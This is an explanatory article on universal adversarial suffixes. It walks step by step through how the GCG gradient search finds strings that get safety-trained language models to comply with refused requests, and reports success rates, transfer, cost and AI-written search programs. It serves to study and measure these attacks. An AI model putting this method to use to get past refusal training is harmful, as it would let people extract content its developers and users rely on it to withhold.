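# Universal adversarial prompts: how optimization finds rare failures in language models, and whether they transfer

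## Adversarial prompts, natural probability and the choice of inputs

A universal adversarial prompt is a short string of text that makes a safety-trained language model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse. The string usually looks like a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code that an ordinary user would almost never type. Search programs can find such strings with a modest amount of computation, and some of the strings also work on models that were not used in the search. The subject belongs partly to the statistics of rare events, which usually concerns how often a model fails on the inputs it normally receives, and partly to computer security, which concerns whether anyone can make it fail.

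### Tokens, refusal and the place of a suffix

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Most developers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains with a toy alphabet. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Vocabularies have grown over time. Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,256 and OpenAI's GPT-4o has 200,019, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025).

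Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ). Software picks one of these tokens, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

Chat models also "continue a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* puts it. Developers first train a model on a huge corpus, then fine-tune it on conversations in which special control tokens mark who is speaking. Further safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation after a harmful request. This training works fairly well against plain requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five commercial models 388 harmful requests with nothing added. GPT-4 complied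 with 8.0% of them, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2 with none.

In such a test, the model receives one long sequence: the operator's instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. The user controls only the text of the request. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that a search has chosen to change the model's response. It is appended to the unchanged request, before the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues searched for were 20 tokens long.

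### Failing on average and failing when someone chooses

For a given model and a given bad behaviour, such as complying with a request that the developer trained the model to refuse, the failure region F is the set of all inputs on which the model shows that behaviour. The natural distribution D is the probability distribution of the inputs the model receives when nobody is trying to make it fail. The natural probability is the chance that an input x drawn from D falls in F, written Pr(x ∈ F).

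Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the same kind of quantity as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where M(x) is the model's output and C is a yes-or-no test applied to it. In this notation, F depends on the model and the test, so a test that counts fewer outputs as harmful shrinks F. D depends on the users, and a change in users can change the natural probability by orders of magnitude even if the model's weights stay the same. Small natural probabilities are hard to measure. Wu and Hilton point out that when the true probability is well below 1/n, the failure rate observed on n random inputs is almost always zero, so such a sample cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

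Small natural probabilities still matter at scale. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), deployed models process billions of queries a day. A model that fails on one natural input in a million would fail about a thousand times per billion queries, and whether that is tolerable depends on the failure.

An opponent has no reason to draw inputs from the natural distribution D. Worst-case selection means choosing the input that makes failure most likely within a stated budget. Let R(b) be the set of inputs that a search can reach with budget b, counted in model evaluations or computing operations. The question is then whether R(b) contains any member of the failure region F, regardless of its probability under D. One reachable failure is enough, since the opponent can send it repeatedly. The definition must include a budget because someone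 with unlimited computing could try every input, and every model with a non-empty failure region would count as equally broken.

A test that uses hostile prompts is not necessarily a worst-case test. Jones and colleagues had another model write 100,000 queries meant to extract dangerous information about each of a list of substances, and treated them as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Averaging over such queries still gives an average-case measure. Selection begins when somebody keeps only the attempts that worked, or uses the result of one attempt to choose the next.

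### Chance in the reply

So far we have treated each input as either failing or not, which is accurate only when the software always picks the most probable next token. This setting is called greedy decoding or temperature 0, and Wu and Hilton use it to make the model deterministic. Software can also sample from the next-token probabilities, and a higher temperature raises the chance of picking unlikely tokens. With sampling, the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

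For sampled replies, Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query x, p(x), as the chance that a reply to x shows the behaviour. The failure region is then the set of inputs with p(x) above a chosen threshold, such as one half, and the overall failure rate on natural inputs is the average of p(x) over their distribution D.

Separating the draw of the input from the draw of the reply matters because two models with the same average failure rate can differ in how easily an opponent can make them fail. Suppose both models fail at an average rate of one in a million. In the first, every input has p(x) = 10⁻⁶. In the second, one input in a million has p(x) = 1 and all the others have 0. A tester who draws natural queries and samples one reply to each cannot distinguish the two models. An opponent gains nothing by choosing inputs to the first model and needs about a million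 attempts per success. With the second, an opponent who finds a single bad input can reuse it to make the model fail every time.

Real models have some of both. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) isolates chance in the reply by holding the requests fixed: 876 harmful requests without suffixes, put to four open models at four temperatures with five random seeds each, for 70,080 replies in all. Even at temperature 0 some variation may remain, because floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable. At high temperature the wording of a refusal is quite unstable. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined requests that the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses under greedy decoding, and found that 43% of replies sampled at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a known refusal phrase. (Departing from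 the usual phrase is not yet compliance, and the other half were refusals in different words.)

The distinction also affects how to read an attack success rate, the share of tested requests on which the model complies when the suffix is added. Zou and colleagues ran the GPT and Claude models at temperature 0. For PaLM-2, they sampled eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of the eight complied. If each reply has a 0.1 probability of complying, the probability that at least one of eight complies is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so their PaLM-2 figure is not directly comparable with those for GPT and Claude.

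### One string in 10⁹⁰

Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. If a program draws each token independently and uniformly, the probability that it produces a particular 20-token adversarial suffix is about 10⁻⁹⁰. With GPT-4o's larger vocabulary, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶.

The figure of 10⁻⁹⁰ is the probability of drawing one particular 20-token string uniformly at random, not the probability that the model fails. It depends only on the length of the string and the size of the vocabulary, so it would be the same however often the model failed. The probability of hitting F by uniform drawing is 10⁻⁹⁰ multiplied by the number of strings in F, which could be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that one suffix in a billion works for some request. Then about 10⁸¹ suffixes work, and a random draw finds one with probability 10⁻⁹, within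 reach of plain brute force. Working suffixes are clearly not unique, since Zou and colleagues ran the same search from two random seeds and got two suffixes.

Drawing inputs uniformly also approximates D poorly. People type sentences, so D gives most of its weight to text that resembles language and almost none to random tokens. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of plainly worded requests, so some of the failure region F is ordinary English, and those inputs may well have more natural probability than all the meaningless strings in F combined.

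### Adversarial inputs before 2023

Attacks on spam filters go back to at least 2004, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). The modern literature starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would alter a network's label for it. The changes they found were too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such images are extremely improbable but form a dense set, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies close to virtually every test image. They said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such images occur. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt at a theory of the problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*,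 showed that a separate search for each image was unnecessary. A single faint pattern, computed from 10,000 training images, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network.

Researchers next attacked text models. A program can brighten a pixel by one per cent, but it has to replace a token outright. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to estimate which replacement token would most increase the error over a batch of inputs, and repeated the step along the string. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does. Short strings also made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist output whatever text the user supplied. Safety-trained chat models were harder to break, and several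 groups reported that automatic search did not do so reliably until Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient in 2023.

### Rarity, cost and reach

People often conflate three separate questions when they discuss adversarial prompts: how rare a failure is, how much effort it takes to find, and how broadly it transfers to other requests and models.

The probability of a failure does not determine how hard it is to find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard scrambling of any text into 256 bits. The probability of one particular output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random, and comes to about 10⁻⁷⁷, but finding an input that produces that output is computationally infeasible. In the digit-reading networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested, by contrast, rare failures were easy to find.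 On two of them, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, to the precision reported, so random testing at that level would have suggested that the networks were robust. Yet changes of roughly 0.06, found by optimization, caused an error on every image.

A suffix's reach has two parts, universality and transfer. A suffix is universal if it works on many different requests to the same model, including requests not used in the search. It transfers if it also works on a model that was not used to find it. The model used in the search is called the source model, and the other is the target model. The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the image network GoogLeNet fooled it on 79% of unseen images, but fooled five other networks on only 39% to 46%. A pattern computed for another network, VGG-19, was about as universal, fooling VGG-19 on 78% of unseen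 images, but it transferred better, fooling the other five networks on 54% to 74%.

Universality combines a worst-case choice with an average. In the formal definition by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, someone chooses a perturbation v, and v is universal if it changes the label with probability at least 1 − δ over images x drawn from a distribution. Similarly, a search picks an adversarial suffix, and the attack success rate is an average over the requests in the researchers' test set. As Wallace and colleagues observed, anyone can use a universal string once somebody has published it, so one person does the search and later users need almost no effort.

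Who can run the search depends on their access to the model. A white-box search uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box search uses only its replies. (NIST's taxonomy defines the terms more broadly, with white-box also covering knowledge of the training data, and adds a grey-box category in between.) Developers of closed models withhold the weights, so outsiders cannot run a gradient search on those models directly. They can instead optimize prompts on an open model and test whether they transfer to a closed one. Zou and colleagues optimized their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, small models with public weights, and then tried the results on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

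## The 2023 gradient search for a universal suffix

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July 2023. Newer models have since replaced the ones they attacked, but researchers were still running GCG for comparison in October 2026.

A month before the GCG paper appeared, safety-trained chat models still seemed able to withstand automatic search. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two earlier search programs, ARCA and GBDA, on the chat model Vicuna. Even with 30 tokens to alter, the better of the two got toxic output in only 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, they tested the programs on problems with known solutions. They ran up to a million short strings through GPT-2, picked out outputs that occurred about once in a million tries, and had each program search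 for any input that gave the same output. ARCA solved 11% of the problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 31% and 10%. A failed search was therefore weak evidence of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better one would break safety-trained text models. Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the GCG paper.

### The loss function and its target

Compliance is a yes-or-no outcome, which gives a search no hint whether it is getting closer. GCG replaces it with a loss, a number that falls as compliance becomes more likely. Write x₁ to xₙ for the whole input (operator's instructions, request, suffix and markers) and t₁ to t_H for the tokens of an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model begins its reply with exactly these tokens:

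L(x₁ … xₙ) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x₁ … xₙ) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x₁ … xₙ, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A loss of 0 means the model is certain to start this way, and a loss of 4 means a probability of about 1.8%. Once the loss falls below log 2, about 0.69, the whole opening has a probability above one half. Each token in it must then also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will produce the opening word for word.

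The loss covers only the opening of the reply. A complete harmful answer would make a poor target, because a request usually has many possible answers and the model might assign a low probability to the particular wording chosen. It would also fit only one request, but a universal suffix has to work on many. Carlini and colleagues also give a computational reason for using a fixed opening. The software can compute all its token probabilities in a single run of the model, whereas judging a free reply requires generating it token by token.

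Zou and colleagues also decided against a single-token target. If the target were only "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and tell a joke. An opening that repeats the request keeps the reply on the subject.

The attack relies on the model continuing as it began. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why it often does. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters, opened with one of two refusal phrases on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. When they wrote the first words of a refusal into the replies of the base version, which lacks the safety training, its rate of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Conversely, when they wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer into the replies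 of safety-trained models, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of tokens grew. On harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of the base and safety-trained versions differed mostly over the first few tokens.

So safety training had mainly changed how these models start a reply, and once a suffix changes that start, little else prevents a harmful answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) explains GCG's success the same way. It is less clear whether newer models share the weakness to the same degree. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens, but bases this on the earlier work by Qi and colleagues.

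### One round of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one of its 20 tokens per round. Finding the best change would require running the model on every replacement at every position, about 640,000 strings per round with Llama 2's vocabulary, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to try.

A token enters the model as a one-hot indicator, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Real text produces only lists of this kind, but the model's arithmetic also works on fractions, so the software can calculate how the loss would change if any entry rose slightly. These responses make up the gradient. If g_v is the gradient entry for token v, and c is the token now in that position, then replacing c with v should change the loss by roughly g_v − g_c. Since g_c is the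 same for every candidate, the candidates can be ranked by g_v alone. One backward pass through the model gives these estimates for all 20 positions and takes an amount of computation comparable to an ordinary run.

The estimates are crude, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a token is a complete jump. GCG therefore uses them only to draw up a shortlist, and checks candidates from it exactly. A round goes as follows:

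1. Compute the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. With 20 positions this gives 5,120 possible changes.
3. Draw 512 of these changes at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting strings and compute the exact loss.
5. Adopt the string with the lowest loss and begin the next round from there.

In the main experiments, the search stopped after 500 rounds. In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues describe it, each round adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

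An invented example makes the division of labour clearer. Suppose the vocabulary consists of five tokens, *ka*, *lo*, *mi*, *ru* and *ta*, and the current suffix is *ka ka ka*, with a loss of 4.0. The program shortlists two tokens per position and tests four candidates. The gradient favours *ta* and *lo* for the first position, *mi* and *ru* for the second, and *ru* and *ta* for the third. Of these six changes, the random draw picks the following four:

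| Candidate | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| *ta ka ka* | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| *ka mi ka* | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| *ka ka ru* | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| *ka ka ta* | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The search adopts *ka ka ta*, which raises the probability of the target opening from 1.8% to 7.4%. The gradient had ranked this candidate last of the four on the shortlist, but the search selected it based on the exact test.

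Nearly all of this procedure predates GCG. In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues used it to find out what language models know, not to attack them. They searched for a few extra words that would make a fill-in-the-blank model sort film reviews into positive and negative without further training. With five unrelated words, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they wrote by hand.

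AutoPrompt chooses one position first and tests replacements only there. In the example above, if it had chosen the first position, it could only have picked *ta ka ka* or *lo ka ka*. GCG spreads its tests over all the positions, and Zou and colleagues credit this seemingly small change with most of the improvement. They gave both methods a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and 512 tests per round. Taken literally, those settings further disadvantage AutoPrompt, because its one position offers only 256 different candidates, so at least half of its tests must be repeats.

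### One suffix for 25 requests

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues optimized it over 25 training requests at once. Each request has its own target opening, which restates the request, but all of them share the same suffix. The program computes a gradient for each request in every round, limits its length to one so that no single request can dominate, and adds the gradients up. It uses the sum to make the shortlists, then tries each of the 512 candidates on all the requests and adopts the one with the lowest total loss.

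The search starts with one of the 25 requests and adds another each time the suffix works on all those already included. Zou and colleagues got better results this way than by starting with all 25. If the search gets stuck, it never uses the remaining requests. The search can add up losses over several models in the same way, as Zou and colleagues did for the suffixes they later tried on commercial chatbots.

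### The cost, and the number of possible strings

For one request, the search evaluates 512 × 500 = 256,000 candidates and computes 500 gradients. The universal version tests the same number of candidate suffixes but runs each on up to 25 requests, for a maximum of 6.4 million evaluations. The actual number is lower because the early rounds use only a few requests.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, count 513,000 evaluations across two models. That matches 512 candidates and one gradient per round on each model, with no extra evaluations for multiple requests. They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where a single gradient step can be enough. The amount of computation is still small in absolute terms. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues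 (2024), in *HarmBench*, needed 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to make a suffix for one request to a 7-billion-parameter model.

The 256,000 candidates are about one in 5 × 10⁸⁴ of the possible 20-token suffixes for Llama 2, but that ratio means little unless we know how many of the others would also have worked. The success rate of 256,000 random suffixes would be a more useful comparison, but Zou and colleagues compared GCG only with other gradient searches. Their experiment therefore shows that a search of this size is enough, but not how much of the success is due to the gradient and how much to the number of trials.

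The suffixes are very improbable as text. Jain and colleagues tried a filter that blocks any prompt with a lower average probability per token than every plain request in Zou and colleagues' benchmark. It caught all the attacks on Vicuna-7B. They then changed the loss to also reward more natural text, but the search could not achieve both aims. As they put more weight on naturalness, the success rate fell below that of the plain requests. This result comes from 2023 search programs and does not rule out fluent suffixes that GCG was too weak to find.

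### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. The string test was stricter because the model had to output the target string exactly. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and in this test the search controlled the user's entire message. For the requests, they counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. They ran a separate search for each of 100 strings and 100 requests, then optimized one shared suffix over 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

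They also ran AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA with suffixes of the same length for the same 500 rounds. PEZ and GBDA do most of their work on continuous quantities. PEZ moves through the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and keeps returning to the nearest real tokens. GBDA adjusts a probability distribution over tokens at each position. The figures are success rates in per cent:

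| Model and method | Exact string | Own suffix for each request | Shared suffix, 25 training requests | Shared suffix, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B, PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
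| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt and GCG both succeeded on 98% of the held-out requests, so a search method published in 2020 was already enough to break that model. GCG did better on Vicuna only when the model had to produce an exact string. Llama 2 was harder to break, with GCG succeeding on 84% of held-out requests and AutoPrompt on 35%. In the exact-string tests, the search was steering the output as well as suppressing refusals, because a model that had merely stopped refusing would not produce a prescribed 16-token sentence by chance.

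Mazeika and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on GCG, later ran the same methods on 200 new requests, and the methods ranked in the same order. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG with a separate suffix for each request succeeded on 34.5% of requests, AutoPrompt on 17.0%, and PEZ and GBDA on none. On Vicuna-7B, PEZ and GBDA succeeded on 18.2% and 16.3%, less than the 21.5% with no suffix.

### Why a shared suffix beat suffixes made for one request

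GCG's results on Llama 2 are the strangest in the table. The shared suffix succeeded on 88% of its training requests and 84% of the held-out ones, while suffixes made for a single request succeeded on only 56%. One would expect the single-request suffixes to do better, since each search had only one request to satisfy and could in principle have found the shared suffix too. Whenever a search failed on a request that the shared suffix can handle, it missed a suffix that works.

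Zou and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may come from the difference between the loss and compliance. A suffix made for one request can raise the probability of one particular sentence through wording that has little to do with refusal, and the model may then produce that sentence and refuse in the next. A suffix that has to produce 25 different openings cannot rely on the wording of any one of them. Zou and colleagues noticed anecdotally that suffixes optimized over several requests and models more often contained readable fragments, some of which resembled an instruction to begin the reply in the desired way.

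The shared search may also be a better search. It uses up to 25 times as many evaluations and averages out some of the noise in the individual gradients. Each new request also changes the loss, which could help the search when it gets stuck. The 2023 results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 56 versus 84 out of 100. Chance in the search is harder to rule out, because the 56% summarizes 100 separate searches while the 84% comes from one suffix. Another run might have produced a much better or worse suffix.

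Mazeika and colleagues later found that suffixes made for one request did better than shared suffixes on all three sizes of Llama 2. The success rates were 34.5% against 20.0% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 28.0% against 8.7% for the one with 13 billion, and 36.0% against 5.5% for the one with 70 billion. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the single-request rate was about 22 points lower than in the 2023 paper, and the shared rate was 64 points lower. The cause is uncertain because both the requests and the method of judging replies had changed. If the 2023 paper's requests were similar to one another, that would explain why the shared rate fell more, since such similarity helps only shared suffixes.

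### Similar requests and lenient judges

AdvBench contains many similar requests. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 by hand and had an uncensored version of Vicuna generate more from random samples of five. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after removing requests that repeated another's meaning. If the 500 requests were spread evenly over these behaviours, a random training set of 25 would cover about 20 of them, and roughly a third of the held-out requests would be rewordings of training requests. To reach 84%, the suffix must have worked on about three quarters of the other held-out requests, even if it succeeded on every reworded one. Assuming an even spread, then, the suffix was universal within AdvBench. A less even spread would mean more overlap and a weaker conclusion.

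Two models of 7 billion parameters are a narrow basis for general conclusions, but Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within model families up to 70 billion parameters. Training made a much larger difference. Meta had hardened Llama 2 through several rounds in which people tried to make it misbehave, so its results are better evidence about safety training than Vicuna's.

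Judging the replies is a bigger problem. Zou and colleagues relied partly on human judgment to decide whether a reply was a genuine attempt to comply. Many later studies looked for stock refusal phrases instead, and Mazeika and colleagues showed that such scores can shift by up to 30% depending only on how many tokens of the reply the software generates. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that existing evaluation methods considerably overstate success compared with human judgments. One reason is that attacks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse.

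Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this matters for GCG. They used 50 AdvBench requests without near-duplicates and ran the search for 250 rounds. They then scored the same replies in several ways, including a search for refusal phrases and a stricter judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, which also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without a suffix and then with one:

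| Target model | Refusal phrases: without, with suffix | Stricter judge: without, with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0, 34 | 0, 18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30, 90 | 24, 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8, 74 | 0, 28 |

The suffixes tripled Vicuna's failure rate by the phrase count, but added only ten points, or five requests out of 50, by the stricter judge. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from replies that neither refused nor gave much of an answer. The stricter judge still found some successes with a suffix on Llama 2 and Qwen3, where it found none without one. Nguyen and colleagues were not trying to replicate the 2023 experiment. They ran half as many rounds, sampled the replies at a temperature above zero, and had no human labels to check the judge against. Their figures cannot directly correct the 98% and 84% reported in 2023, but they are a good reason to read those numbers as rates of attempted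 compliance.

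## Later searches: larger models and search programs written by AI agents

Since 2023, developers have trained larger models and put more work into refusals, while researchers have published more than twenty search programs meant to improve on GCG. The developers' changes tend to make search harder and the new programs tend to make it easier, so the net effect depends on the model, the program and the budget.

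### Larger models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three chat models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. They scored the replies both by the absence of stock refusal phrases and by GPT-4o's judgment of whether the reply was harmful. They also tried a second set of requests, all of which asked for harmful code. The table gives success rates in per cent:

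| Target model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, judged by GPT-4o | Code requests, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 93.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68.7 | 39.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | – | 4.0 | 12.3 |

The phrase count overstated success. For the smallest model, at least 31 of the 93 points came from replies that GPT-4o did not classify as harmful. The count was useless for GPT-OSS because it writes out its reasoning before answering and rarely uses the usual refusal phrases in that reasoning.

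By either score, success on AdvBench fell as the models got larger. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more complicated loss, in which a search gets stuck more easily, but they did not test this. The three models also come from three developers with different safety training, so size isn't the only difference. On the code requests, the two smaller models did about equally badly.

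The search was also small, with 200 rounds of 100 candidates each, or 20,000 in all, compared with 256,000 for a single request in 2023. A model that takes a longer search to break would look robust in this test, so a longer search might succeed against GPT-OSS much more often than the 4% reported.

### Counting operations

Searches with the same number of rounds can use very different amounts of computation. A round on a large model takes more than a round on a small one, and a round of GCG takes far more than one attempt with a ready-made prompt. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and computing a gradient adds about 4NL more. Unlike running time, this count does not depend on the hardware,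 and researchers can convert it into energy or money for a given machine.

The 2023 search evaluated 256,000 candidates for one request on a 7-billion-parameter model. By this measure, it took about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations if each evaluation covered 100 tokens.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on three sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, which removes most of the differences in training. They measured how many operations it took on average to break half of the 200 requests:

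| Qwen2.5 model | Operations to reach 50% success | Success after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 99% |
| 3 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 81% |
| 7 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 73% |

The search took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, mostly because larger models take more compute to run. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each evaluation takes about 15 times as much compute, which leaves a factor of only 1.3 for additional search. This division is rough because the totals also include the judge's compute, which does not grow with the target. Ordinary queries also take about 15 times as much compute on the largest model, so breaking it took only slightly more compute relative to normal use.

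These searches were very short, with at most ten rounds of 128 candidates, and a request counted as broken if any reply during the search was harmful. The 99% success rate therefore probably includes requests that the smallest model would have answered with little optimization of the prompt.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied a wider range of sizes, mostly with models they had fine-tuned to classify text. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another from the same family, despite being more than 50 times as large. Attacks on different sizes of Qwen2.5 needed similar numbers of rounds, which agrees with the small factor of 1.3 above. Among safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, however, larger models resisted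 GCG better. For any given model, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more operations, so a single success rate applies only to a particular number of operations.

Training can matter more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. GCG succeeded on every request to the base version, on 31% after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and on 54% after the two remaining stages. They also found that GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 67% of requests to a version with additional safety training. They attribute the increase to the safety-training examples, which were attacks in ordinary language and did not resemble GCG's suffixes.

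Evidence on the most capable commercial models comes mainly from human testers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the time experts needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although they eventually broke every model. General capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credited the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had withstood its tests, while two others, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each broke for under $300.

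### An agent that rewrites the search program

In *Claudini* (March 2026, since revised), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues used an AI agent to improve the search programs. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, running in a coding tool, 33 published programs and their scores. The agent read the results so far, wrote a new variant, ran it on a graphics processor, checked the score and started again. It wrote only programs that search for suffixes, not the suffixes themselves.

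The score was the average loss on a set of training targets, and each search was limited to 10¹⁷ operations. For a 7-billion-parameter model and the short inputs in this test, that limit allows roughly 290,000 evaluations, about as many as the 2023 search used. A program could use its operations in any way, for example by computing more gradients and evaluating fewer candidates.

Each target was a sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The program had to find a 15-token suffix that, with no text before it, made the model output exactly this sequence. Random targets keep safety training from affecting the results. A search for an affirmative opening can succeed because the opening was well chosen or because the model was already close to complying. A model is unlikely to produce ten random tokens unprompted, and safety training doesn't teach it to refuse them,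 so a lower loss has to come from a better search. A solution should also exist, because the suffix has room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. A failure is therefore due to the program. Carlini and colleagues had used the same reasoning in 2023 when they tested search programs on problems with known solutions.

The agent trained on three models in turn, moving on when progress stalled. For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues used an automatic tuner to adjust the settings of the 25 best published programs, with 100 trials for each program on Qwen-2.5-7B. They then tested the programs on new random targets and on two models the agent had not used. The losses below are averages per token, so a loss of 0.27 means a typical target token has a probability of about 76%, and 2.24 means about 11%.

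| Model | Plain GCG | Best tuned published program | Agent's best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in training) | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (not used in training) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The most striking result is on Qwen-2.5-7B. On the training targets, the agent's loss was 0.12, about twelve times lower than the best tuned program's 1.41. On new targets, its loss was 0.27 per token, about eight times lower than the tuned program's 2.24. At those losses, the model would produce a whole ten-token target with a probability of about 7% using the agent's result, compared with about 2 in 10 billion using the tuned program's.

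The tenfold improvement does not hold in general. On average over the five models, the agent's loss was only about a quarter lower than that of the best tuned program. On Llama-2-7B it was no better than plain GCG, even though the agent had trained on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, one published program with its original settings reached a loss of 0.27, far below the agent's 1.41. The results on Llama-3-8B are better evidence that the improvement carries over to other models, because neither the agent nor the tuner had used that model.

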